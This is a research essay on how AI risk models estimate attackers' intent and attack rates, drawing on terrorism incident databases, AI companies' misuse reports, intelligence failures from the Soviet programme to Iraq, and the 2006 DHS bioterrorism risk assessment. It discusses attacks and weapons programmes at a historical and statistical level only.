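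START also maintains the Global Terrorism Database, which covers terrorist attacks of every kind since 1970. It includes failed attacks but excludes plots that never reached an attempt. An analyst who used it to estimate how many people want to use a biological weapon would miss people who gave up or were arrested before making an attempt.

The number of biological cases depends heavily on the rule used to count them. The online course text *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* mentions six commonly identified incidents.

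| Rule | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Commonly identified incidents (the course text) | 6 |
| Confirmed terrorist cases, 1900–2000, threats included (Carus) | 27 |
| Alleged terrorist cases, 1900–2000, threats included (Carus) | 54 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks, 1990–2024, toxins included (Binder) | 28 |
| All events, 1990–2024, plots and toxins included (Binder) | about 132 |

About half of the biological events Binder examined involved a toxin such as ricin, and he found no attack or attempted attack with any other biological agent since 2011. Toxins matter little in AI risk models of epidemics because they do not spread from person to person.

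### Who and what the Maryland records contain

Chemical agents account for 83.5% of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks. Only 65 attacks are known to have killed anyone through the agent itself, which is 23% of the total, although the report gives the figure as 31.3%. Known deaths total 546 over 35 years.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks make up well under 1% of the more than 200,000 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database. This is useful evidence about the choice of weapon, but a risk model needs the share among people who could have mounted such an attack, and most of those who chose guns and bombs could not have.

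Researchers can learn more about how attackers choose weapons from abandoned plots. Binder knows of 32 cases in which plotters gave up on an unconventional weapon, and in 12 of them a plot with conventional weapons followed. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan in favour of a bomb on an aircraft, and when that failed, it returned to a chemical plan, which the police stopped. Binder suspects that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first considered unconventional weapons without leaving a public trace. If so, the true number of abandoned plots is much higher than 32.

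The share of known events that got as far as an attempted attack also varies widely between movements. All 22 anti-abortion events in the database did, compared with 2 of 22 right-wing events. Binder labels this share "Success %", even though it includes attempted attacks. One possible reason for the gap is that police had infiltrated right-wing groups and stopped their plots early, while attacks on clinics came to light only when they happened. If so, someone who used the column to compare the two movements' competence would actually be comparing how closely police watched them.

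Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. China reported 24 events in the whole period, and 22 of them came from one group in 1998. In a separate Maryland database of 541 individual perpetrators, 35% operated in the United States. Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts are unusually open. Some cases also surface late. The Rajneeshee commune used a biological agent in 1984, and Carus notes that the first official account appeared in 1997.

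Righetti's reviewers disagreed about whether people with technical training are less likely to become attackers. The database of individuals is relevant to this question but cannot settle it, because education is unknown for 393 of the 541 people. Of the other 148, 54 (36%) had some postgraduate education. The share among all 541 would be 10% if none of the 393 had any, and 83% if all of them did. Journalists may also be more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one, which would inflate the 36%.

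Motive is better documented, and it differs from what most AI scenarios assume. Of the 184 people who acted alone, 136 were criminals without a known ideology. Twelve lone perpetrators killed five or more people each, 203 in total, and all twelve were criminals. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. Binder adds that sophisticated work with biological agents has been extremely rare and confined to criminals with inside access. Criminologists and detectives know people like these better than specialists in extremist ideology, who would have little to say about them.

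### From a count to an attempt rate

The absence of non-toxin biological attacks since 2011 can serve as a worked example. Binder's team collected events up to June 2024, so the quiet period is about 12.5 years. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−12.5 × attacks per year)

The probability of recording no attacks falls to 5% at a rate of 3.0 / 12.5 = 0.24 attacks a year. Much higher rates are hard to reconcile with the record. The record sets no lower limit, because a rate of one attack per million years would also fit a record of no attacks.

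An analyst who needs a full range has to add a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. The Jeffreys prior, a common one for counts of rare events, gives a 90% range of 0.00016 to 0.15 attacks a year. The top is about a thousand times the bottom, and the bottom comes almost entirely from the assumption.

Turning this into a rate per person requires a population. Righetti counts about 20 million science graduates, so 0.24 attacks a year is 0.012 per million graduates. Righetti's model uses a higher rate for them, 0.03 per million, but its "attempt" is a month of serious effort, whereas Binder's count of zero covers attacks or attempted attacks that became public. Whether the model is too pessimistic therefore depends on how many serious efforts lead to a publicly known attack or attempted attack.

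| Share of serious efforts that end in a publicly known attack or attempted attack | Highest plausible number of serious efforts per year | Per million science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 8% | 3 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 24 | 1.2 |

The 8% row uses Righetti's guess at how many people who work on a weapon for one month are still working on it after twelve. If only those people get as far as an attack, the model's rate fits the record, and so would a rate five times higher. Nobody has measured the share in the first column, and it makes a hundredfold difference to the answer. A better count of attacks would not reduce the uncertainty about that share.

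Counting plots as well would give a figure above zero. Roughly 65 of Binder's events since 1990 involved a biological agent other than a toxin, or nearly two a year. Some were serious, and others were little more than expressions of interest. An analyst would have to read each case to decide whether it belongs in an attempt rate, and two careful readers might well disagree.

Another weakness is that the calculation starts counting just after the last attack. If half of the 28 biological attacks since 1990 used something other than a toxin, the rate of such attacks over the whole period would be 0.4 a year. At that steady rate, the chance of going 12.5 years without one would be less than 1%, so either the rate has fallen or attacks come in clusters. Chemical attacks clearly cluster, with surges from Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to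 2017. At least 43% of all attacks in the database took place in or near an active insurgency.

When a few groups carry out most of the attacks, it is better to count the groups first and then the attacks per group, as Murray and colleagues do in their model. This leaves far fewer cases, which appropriately widens the range of the estimate.

The base rate also depends on the period chosen. The database averages about 17 events a year, but no year since 2017 has had more than 10, so the long-run average gives a base rate at least 1.7 times higher than the recent average. The gap may narrow as more events from recent years are disclosed.

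All of this describes people who could attempt an attack without AI. To use the rate in an AI scenario, a modeller has to assume that the people AI makes capable are as likely to try as those who were already capable. They may be less likely, because some of those who were already capable learned biology in order to use it in an attack. They may be more likely if years of training and a career gave the already capable group something to lose. No incident database covers the newly capable group, because it did not exist until recently.

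### What AI companies report

The companies that run AI systems can observe some people earlier, when they ask for help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish accounts of misuse. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's August 2025 report described the extortion campaign against 17 organisations and a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the software without the company's Claude model. Google's January 2025 report covered government-backed hackers and propaganda operations. Google found that its Gemini models saved these users time but did not give them new abilities.

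Most of the published cases from that year concern fraud, hacking and propaganda. The users wanted computer code, translations, false identities and background on their targets. Those who didn't work for a government mostly wanted money. For cyber models, this is direct evidence on motive, and it supports treating criminals as people who respond to costs and profits.

The cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, partly because a "network" can be one person or a large organisation. A case also appears in a report only if the person uses that company's system, the company notices, and it decides to publish. In an invented example, 1,000 criminals seek an AI system's help in a year, 40% of them use one company's product, the company detects a quarter of those users, and it writes up one in ten of the cases it detects. It therefore publishes ten cases. If better detection catches half of the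 criminals using its product the next year, it publishes twenty, although the number of criminals is the same. A company that publishes nothing may have few criminals among its users or may not be looking for them.

Companies also choose which cases to publish with an audience in mind, and a novel attack they stopped makes a better story than another routine scam. They may never learn about the cases they missed. Police sometimes ask companies not to discuss a case that is under investigation.

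Company analysts cannot see what happens after a conversation, so they rarely know whether someone who asked about a poison was a novelist, a student, an angry person who calmed down or a murderer. Sageman made a similar complaint about research on jihadist websites, where most of the talk had no connection to any plot. The most careful attackers are also the most likely to split their questions between several companies or run a model privately, so the companies' records probably over-represent careless attackers.

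### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Police and court records, by contrast, cover people who did attack. On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. In his notes he denied that it was terrorism and called it a wake-up call for the country. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings.

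In May 2025, a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to a federal complaint against his alleged supplier, the bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosives. He left a recording in which he objected to bringing people into the world without their consent. His views were close to the beliefs that Righetti considered as a possible motive for starting an epidemic, but the bomber used explosives against a single building.

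In both cases the attacker was looking for practical information, and there is no public evidence that the chatbot gave him the idea of attacking. The records are weak evidence of uplift, because information about explosives has long been available online and either man might have managed without the chatbot. They are somewhat better evidence about the choice of weapon, because both men had access to an AI system and still used conventional explosives.

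More cases of attackers consulting chatbots will appear because more people use chatbots. If a country has 100 violent attackers a year and the share who consult a chatbot rises from 10% to 60%, investigators will find 60 cases instead of 10 without any increase in attacks. To detect an effect of chatbots on intent, an analyst would have to track the total number of attacks or compare attackers with similar people who did not attack.

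A case in Canada shows how hard it is to recognise intent in advance. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account after its systems flagged violent content. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the account showed no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Most flagged accounts must belong to people who never hurt anyone. Suppose that 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that its filter catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 harmless users, more than 1,000 for every planner it caught. The number of flagged accounts is therefore useless as a count of attempts, even when the filter is good.

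### Comparing the three kinds of knowledge

Terrorism scholars, criminal investigators and company analysts each see a different part of what goes into an attempt rate.

Scholars with incident databases know most about the choice of weapon, because they can compare hundreds of cases across movements and decades. They are also best able to spot when a proposed base rate mixes insurgents with loners, or hoaxes with attacks. They often have little information on any one person, as the 393 blank entries for education show.

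Investigators know their few cases far better. They can often establish when a person moved from talking to buying materials, which makes them the better source on whether and how fast people act. But an investigator may handle only one or two such cases in a career, and would have to generalise from those to estimate a rate.

Company analysts see requests from people who will never appear in a police file or an incident database, including many who give up. If they also report changes in their own detection methods, they could say how often users ask for help with a kind of attack and whether that number is changing, though not how many of those users intended to carry it out.

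None of them observes what share of capable people want to do mass harm. Joining their records would provide the nearest available substitute. A company could draw a random sample of accounts flagged for violent planning, and researchers under strict privacy rules could check years later how many of the owners had faced charges for an attack or a plot. This would measure how often people who had shown some interest went on to act. Sageman proposed something similar in 2014, when he asked intelligence agencies to release their non-sensitive data to academics.

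## Case histories of weapons programmes and the intelligence judgments on them

In a few cases, outsiders judged what the leaders of a secret weapons programme wanted, and investigators later gained access to the people or documents behind it. The earlier judgments were wrong in different ways. Defectors described the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo talked to researchers, and American forces searched al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan and suspected weapons sites in Iraq.

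| Case | Judgment at the time | Error about intent | Error about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union after 1972 | American officials suspected a secret programme; some leading scientists doubted it | Sceptics wrong, officials right | Far too low |
| Aum Shinrikyo before 1995 | American agencies had no view of the group, and assumed terrorists would not use such weapons | Too low | Too low for chemical weapons; too high for biological ones after the attack |
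| Al-Qaeda before 2001 | Interested, but unable to cause mass casualties | Too low | About right for weapons, too low for research |
| Iraq in 2002 | Had weapons and was making more | Partly right | Far too high |

### The Soviet programme

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Seven years later, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, close to a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected an accident with a weapon, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme in breach of the treaty.

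Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons, considered the meat explanation plausible for years. He had some reason to distrust the US government's claims. In 1981, it had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading a toxin, "yellow rain", in South-East Asia, and Meselson and other scientists found that the samples consisted largely of bee droppings.

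In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western agencies had estimated. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a similar account. That year, President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Meselson's own team later confirmed that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

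The officials had been right about intent, on thin evidence, but wrong about scale. Meselson knew far more biology than most of them, which helped him judge whether meat could cause such an outbreak, but not whether a government that had just signed a treaty would cheat.

Soviet scientists misjudged American intent too. Alibek later wrote that he had assumed the United States was running its own secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. An expert predicting what a government will do therefore needs to know what its leaders believe about their rivals, including any false beliefs.

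### Jenkins's rule and Aum Shinrikyo

For two decades, the best-known view of terrorists' intent came from Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the research organisation RAND. The Los Angeles Times (2008) dates it to a 1975 meeting at Los Alamos, where he said that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". In RAND's *The New Age of Terrorism*, Jenkins writes that terrorists were restrained by their morality, their self-image, their wish to hold their group together, and their fear of losing supporters or provoking a crackdown.

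Jenkins's forecasts were more careful than the slogan. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) wrote that it was impossible to say whether any of the groups then under suspicion would use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that new and more dangerous kinds of adversary might appear. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported him as saying that mass killing would not serve the purposes of most terrorist groups, but that bloodshed would increase as the new century approached.

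Two former White House counter-terrorism officials, cited in Reader's *Globally Aum* (2012), said the accepted wisdom in the early 1990s was that terrorists might want weapons of mass destruction to bargain with but would not use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo then released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and again on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Nobody in the American administration had heard of the cult before the subway attack. A senior law enforcement official told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, "They weren't on our radar screen" (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995).

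The Japanese police knew far more. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, reports that the police traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the cult's front companies within a month of the Matsumoto attack. By mid-November, government chemists had found sarin residue in soil from near an Aum compound, and a national newspaper reported this on New Year's Day. The police were preparing to raid the cult when it struck Tokyo, and Schreiber concludes that it attacked to pre-empt the raid.

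Aum's motive for the Matsumoto attack was harder to believe than the chemistry. In an article almost ready for print on the day of the subway attack, the journalist Andrew Marshall set out the case against Aum over Matsumoto, then asked whether the cult would really commit mass murder just to change the verdict in a civil lawsuit. The head of Aum's chemical squad later told the police that this was the motive. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that the cult wanted to stop three judges from ruling against it in a land dispute.

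The best evidence on how Aum came to want mass death is CNAS (2011), a Center for a New American Security study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. His team, which included Marc Sageman, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, describes how the cult's aims changed gradually. Shoko Asahara, who founded Aum as a yoga school, at first taught that his followers could prevent an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Meanwhile, the group hid an accidental death, killed a member who wanted to leave, and murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. Each crime made it harder for members of the inner circle to back out.

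Bleek thinks the turning point was the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Asahara blamed a world conspiracy in March and taught in April that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. The CIA's *Possible Threats by Aum Shinrikyo to US* (1995) states that he had founded the cult to win political power in Japan, his lifelong ambition. He may have had both religious and political motives, but they lead to different forecasts, because someone who wants to rule a country has a reason to stop short of destroying it.

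After the attack, some investigators overestimated what Aum could do. The Senate staff listed anthrax and botulism among the cult's weapons. Later interviews suggest that Aum probably never obtained a harmful strain of either, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from its attempts to spread them. The interviews are also imperfect evidence, because the former members were recalling events from well over a decade earlier and some were on death row. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018, so nobody can question them again.

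### The "new terrorism"

The Tokyo attack persuaded many experts that the old restraints had gone. Tucker (2001), in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, sets out the usual argument that religious terrorists care only about a small circle of the elect, so they do not worry that too much killing will cost them support, and that they are not trying to persuade their opponents of anything.

By July 1995, the State Department's counter-terrorism coordinator was predicting that such attacks would probably happen again, according to Reader. Reader also reports that the United States spent billions of dollars on protection against chemical and biological weapons between 1998 and 2001. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) lists Graham Allison's forecast and Lugar's survey among the results of the fear of such attacks. A few scholars objected, but Reader describes them as a marginalised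 minority. One of them, David Rapoport, argued that Aum had not crossed any threshold and that governments should stay focused on conventional weapons.

The "new terrorism" argument held that some groups now wanted mass death and would use chemical or biological weapons to cause it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 supported the first claim but not the second, since the hijackers used knives and aircraft. Some experts had judged the intent correctly. The National Commission on Terrorism, quoted in RAND's *This Time It Is Different* (2001), had warned in June 2000 that terrorists were trying to cause mass casualties on American soil. Reader thinks the preoccupation with Aum had shaped official expectations enough to make the attacks a surprise, but that it would be an overstatement to say it helped the hijackers succeed. A modeller who uses a single number for both the wish for mass harm and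 the choice of weapon could make the same mistake.

Jenkins changed his mind about terrorists' intent but much less about the danger of nuclear attacks. Miller's *Catastrophe Update* reports that by 2006 Jenkins was writing that "many (although not all)" terrorists wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), he still called the danger of nuclear terrorism overblown, while John Lauder, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued that it was growing.

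Jenkins's original rule may well still hold for most terrorist groups, but nearly all the risk of a mass-casualty attack comes from the exceptions. If 995 groups in 1,000 hold back and 5 do not, those 5 determine the attempt rate, and an expert who perfectly describes the typical group has said nothing about them.

### Al-Qaeda before 2001

In 2004, President Bush appointed a commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. A different commission later wrote *World at Risk*. The Robb–Silberman commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) compares what the agencies believed about al-Qaeda before the war in Afghanistan with what they learned from captured documents and prisoners.

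Before the war in Afghanistan, analysts judged that al-Qaeda had no nuclear device and could not cause mass casualties with chemical or biological weapons. The war confirmed both judgments. Analysts also believed that the group had "probably" obtained a small quantity of one dangerous biological agent, which the public version of the report calls Agent X, but they had no evidence that anyone was producing it. In fact, al-Qaeda had been running a well-organised programme at several sites for two years. An official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center said that the agencies had "entirely missed" the programme's size and might never have realised it without a few papers found in Afghanistan.

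The commission calls this an underestimate of both capability and intention. Misjudging the intention seems the more important mistake. Al-Qaeda's ability to kill people with Agent X was about as limited as analysts had thought, but they did not know how much work the group was putting in. The commission adds that some of the later reporting is of questionable reliability, so the programme may have been less advanced than the documents and prisoners suggested.

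Even the correct judgments were poorly supported. Analysts had no hard data and did not test their assumptions when they concluded that Osama bin Laden had no nuclear device. They would still have scored well under a rule such as the Brier score, because it does not measure the quality of reasoning.

Responsibility for assessing al-Qaeda's weapons efforts was split between three groups of analysts who seldom worked together. Specialists in state weapons programmes knew the technology, terrorism analysts knew the group, and regional analysts knew Afghanistan. In 2000, some of the weapons specialists thought their terrorism colleagues were exaggerating the threat, because a group without a state behind it, in a country as poor as Afghanistan, lacked the means for sophisticated weapons. This was a reasonable argument about al-Qaeda's capability but poor evidence of its intent. The commission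 generally favours competing assessments, but it found these useless because the two sides never talked through their disagreement.

Western warnings may have prompted al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. In a 1999 message that journalists later found on a computer in Kabul, bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of them only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Bleek reports that Asahara, after his followers' repeated failures, decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat in similar warnings to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Adversaries can read expert forecasts too, so publishing an estimate of their intent may change that intent.

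Even after September 11, it was uncertain how many people al-Qaeda wanted to kill. In *Bioterrorism*, Roberts (2003), a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote that there is a huge difference between using a biological weapon and exploiting its full power to kill. He noted that one of the September 11 plotters, when asked why they had not attacked nuclear power plants, answered that "things would have gotten out of hand". Roberts did not claim to know what this meant. In a risk model, an actor's wish to attack and the scale of harm it wants are therefore separate quantities.

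### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Robb–Silberman commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments on Iraq's weapons. For each type of weapon, analysts had relied heavily on one piece of evidence. For nuclear weapons it was a purchase of aluminium tubes, for chemical weapons a pattern of suspicious shipments, and for biological weapons the testimony of a defector code-named Curveball, who lied about mobile laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* quotes the commission's finding that the agencies' reliance on him was the "primary reason" for their mistake about biological weapons.

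Analysts trusted such evidence because it matched what they already believed. Silberman told reporters that analysts had relied on assumptions from the 1991 Gulf War (RFE/RL). The CIA director later said that analysts would have needed substantial new streams of information showing that Iraq had abandoned its programmes before they could conclude that it had no weapons. They required far less evidence to conclude that it did.

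Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that a round of inspections would miss them half the time. If inspectors find nothing, the probability should fall to 82%, and after three such rounds to 53%. An analyst who treats each empty site as proof of clever hiding stays at 90% however many sites are empty.

The analysts were partly right about intent. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to restart his programmes once international sanctions ended, and that he had left his enemies unsure what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran. The analysts mistakenly treated what they knew of his wishes as evidence of what he had. The weapons specialists had made the opposite mistake with al-Qaeda, treating its low capability as evidence of weak intent. An elicitation can guard against both errors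 by asking about intent and capability separately and requiring evidence for each.

Consulting outside experts would not necessarily have helped. In his 2003 paper, Roberts treated the mobile laboratories as real and worried that Iraq's biological weapons had become more advanced than experts realised. He reasoned carefully about when Saddam Hussein might use them, arguing for example that Saddam would have to limit the killing if he hoped to frighten the Americans into making peace. But Iraq did not have these weapons. Twenty experts who have all read the same false report provide much less information than twenty who formed their opinions independently.

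The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted evidence to please politicians. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the report had left its most damning story until almost 200 pages in. Two CIA analysts had lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. At least one of them raised these doubts only in 2003, after the invasion, so the case does not explain the 2002 estimate, but it does suggest that analysts could lose their positions for dissenting. In a 2004 survey at the CIA's weapons centre, which the commission cites, 7% of analysts said they had experienced or seen a judgment being changed to suit a customer. That is a good reason to collect analysts' estimates anonymously.

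### Scientists, analysts and organisations

Kathleen Vogel, who later reviewed Righetti's model, thinks part of the problem is whom analysts talk to. Her 2014 Belfer Center brief draws on a dispute that began in 2011, when an American biosecurity advisory board had to decide whether two teams should publish experiments on bird flu. The board's members read the papers and spoke to the two lead scientists, but did not visit the laboratories or interview at length the people who had done the work. They therefore could not tell how much the results depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. Vogel argues that without knowing this, nobody could say whether a terrorist group could repeat the experiments.

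The intelligence units responsible for biological threats did not see the papers or the board's discussions, and became involved only after the board made its first recommendation. Vogel found that these units had only ad hoc links with scientists and virtually no contact with social scientists who could have told them about terrorists' motives. The case shows the need for social scientists more clearly than the need for closer links with scientists. The board of outside advisers that concentrated on written technical detail included many scientists, so better access to scientists would not by itself have fixed the problem. Vogel proposes that a mediator bring analysts and several kinds of expert together and draw out the weaknesses in each position.

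Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, studied the histories of past programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012). She concluded that materials and equipment matter less than whether an organisation can keep skilled people together, let them learn from one another and manage them steadily over years. Secrecy makes this harder because it divides a team into small groups that cannot discuss their work with each other.

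Aum fits the argument well. It had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but Asahara's enthusiasms changed quickly, and his lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Libya fits too, because American intelligence knew fairly accurately what nuclear equipment it had bought but misjudged how soon it could use it. Analysts estimated that Libya could have enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, a date that proved unrealistic when the country opened its programme to inspectors in 2004. The Robb–Silberman commission found that analysts had sometimes mistaken buying equipment for being able to use it. The Soviet programme is a partial counter-example, since it achieved a great deal in secret, though with the resources of a superpower.

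Organisation also affects intent. A lone attacker only has to make up their own mind, but a group has to recruit people who agree, keep them from leaving, and carry on after bad news. Scholars of cults and extremist movements can judge these things better than biologists can.

Some of what the critics asked for has happened. Since 2007, an official directive has required American analysts to separate evidence from assumption and to state their uncertainty. The agencies' 2021 summary of their views on the origin of Covid set out their disagreements and gave a level of confidence for each position. The National Counterproliferation Center, which dates from the 2005 reforms, later took on biosecurity, but in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to fold its work into other parts of the Director's office. The new rules affect how analysts write more than whom they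 consult, so they do not resolve Vogel's complaint about social scientists.

### From a case to a number

A good case history can prove that a motive exists. Before 1995, a modeller could reasonably have put the share of groups willing to kill thousands of strangers with a nerve agent close to zero. Aum Shinrikyo showed that at least one such group existed, so the share could not be zero.

Cases also show how plans form and change, which helps in structuring a model. After the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, then started again in 1992. When its biological weapons failed, it relied on chemical ones, so a model of biological attacks alone would have counted Aum as a harmless failure. Aum also kept trying for about five years. Under Righetti's rule that half of attackers give up each time the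 required effort doubles, fewer than 2% of those who put in a month would last that long. The rule is about individuals and tiny groups, and a rich organisation with a captive membership may be much more persistent.

Like interviews with attackers, the cases cannot supply a rate, because a modeller also has to know how many comparable groups there were. If the world had 100 sects as wealthy, isolated and apocalyptic as Aum in the 1990s, its example would suggest that about 1 in 100 such groups attempts mass murder. With 10,000 such sects, the figure would be 1 in 10,000. Danzig and his co-authors compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers prove harmless but some are loaded, but their study describes only one group in detail.

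The problem is worse because the best-known cases are unusual. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, and scholars write books about the strangest groups. Roberts mentions that a few earlier terrorist groups dabbled in chemical and biological weapons and turned away from them as unnecessary or counterproductive. Hardly anyone has studied those groups in comparable depth. Intelligence successes also get less attention. The Robb–Silberman commission judged the work on Libya to be largely a success, yet far more people remember Iraq. Canadian analysts scored well on ordinary political forecasts, so a modeller who knew only the famous failures would trust analysts too little.

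Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Anyone reading the Japanese press of early 1995 today will notice the reports of sarin in the soil and of a sermon in which Asahara talked about poison gas. Readers at the time also saw a rumour that villagers had made the sarin to incriminate the cult, and the police had at first suspected the man who reported the Matsumoto attack. Marshall remarked that prophets of Armageddon were "a dime a dozen" in Japan, and almost none of the others killed anyone.

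Researchers could test how much an expert's apparent insight depends on knowing the outcome. They would assemble files on perhaps forty extremist groups, some that went on to seek unconventional weapons and some that did not, and end each file at a date before the outcome was known. They would remove names and other identifying details, then ask terrorism scholars, former analysts and generalists to estimate the chance that each group went on to seek such a weapon. Because the researchers would choose the mix of groups, the exercise could not measure how often extremist groups seek these weapons, but it would show which kind of expert can distinguish a group like Aum Shinrikyo from sects that only talked about the end of the world.

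## Government bioterrorism models and the dispute over giving attackers probabilities

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has already tried to put a number on every step of a bioterrorist attack, including the attacker's own decisions, as AI risk modellers are attempting to do now for AI. In 2004, a presidential directive called for a new assessment of biological threats every two years, and DHS finished the first in 2006. It asked the National Academies' National Research Council to review the method. The review committee advised officials not to rely on the results, and DHS disputed the committee's main reasons. They disagreed most about whether experts can usefully give a probability for what an intelligent adversary will decide.

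### How the 2006 assessment worked

The assessment covered 28 biological agents. Battelle, a research contractor, built it around an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step, with a probability on every branch. Battelle borrowed the technique from reactor safety, where one branch might represent a valve opening and another the valve sticking.

*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, lists the tree's 17 stages, from how often each kind of group starts an attack to whether anyone detects it. At five stages, the authorities have a chance to stop or notice the attack. The other twelve are decisions by the attacker, such as which target to choose.

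Each route through the tree is a scenario. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along the route, and its risk is that probability times the expected deaths. Based on the committee's figures, the full tree could have about a billion routes, or 36 million per agent, although many end early because the attack fails. Once the attacker has chosen an agent, a typical scenario has a probability of around 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people.

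Battelle added up the risk from each agent's scenarios and divided it by the total for all 28 agents. The final report therefore ranked the agents by their share of the risk, without giving the expected number of deaths.

### Who supplied the probabilities

Accounts differ on whose judgments went into the tree. The committee understood that most of the experts worked at Battelle. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, by five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), mentions dozens of biological weapons experts. DHS emphasised the role of intelligence analysts. Battelle's briefing slides, which DHS (2008) attached to its reply, show a mixture of experts.

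For the frequency of attacks, Battelle combined historical records from around the world with advice from the intelligence agencies. It did this separately for international terrorist organisations, groups with state support, domestic groups, and individuals or small groups. For the choice of target, the assessors compared eight types in pairs. For the choice of agent, intelligence analysts made a rough ranking, based mainly on how familiar terrorists were with each one, and Battelle scored the agents on their practical characteristics. It then combined the two:

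probability of choosing an agent = (analysts' figure)^0.6 × (Battelle's figure)^0.4

If the analysts considered one agent four times as likely to be chosen as another, and Battelle's scoring favoured the second by the same margin, the formula would make the first only 1.3 times as likely as the second (4^0.6 ÷ 4^0.4). Battelle's technical scoring could therefore almost cancel out the views of the people who studied terrorists' intentions.

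The experts also struggled with the format of the questions. Battelle asked for the chance that an attacker would choose one option, then for the chance of the next if the attacker rejected the first, with a range for each answer. The experts instead divided 100% among all the options at once. They rarely said enough about their uncertainty for Battelle to calculate a range, so its statisticians usually set the ranges themselves and made them deliberately wide. The ranges around the attackers' choices are therefore a poor measure of how sure the experts were.

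### The committee's criticisms

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticises the department's model for problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to its basic approach to modelling terrorists. The committee objected that the model's event tree treated attackers' decisions as random events. If scientists discovered that an agent was far less deadly than previously believed, the model's estimate of deaths would fall, but its probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same.

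The committee wanted analysts to calculate such probabilities from what attackers want and can do. It also doubted that experts could supply them directly. An expert would have to think through an attacker's whole plan to judge how likely one choice was, and the tree needed thousands of these judgments.

Parnell and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that a similar tree built before September 11 would have given a tiny probability to an attack with aircraft on the World Trade Center and so made the risk look insignificant. But any fully specified scenario has a tiny probability, and the tree estimates total risk by adding up the risk from all the scenarios. Their example shows that it is dangerous to look at scenarios one by one, however the analyst arrives at the probabilities.

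The committee also thought it needless for Battelle to give each branch a range of possible probabilities, since only the average affects the expected deaths. If an expert thinks the chance of some choice is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected deaths are the same as if the expert had said 20%. The department replied that the ranges showed leaders how uncertain the results were.

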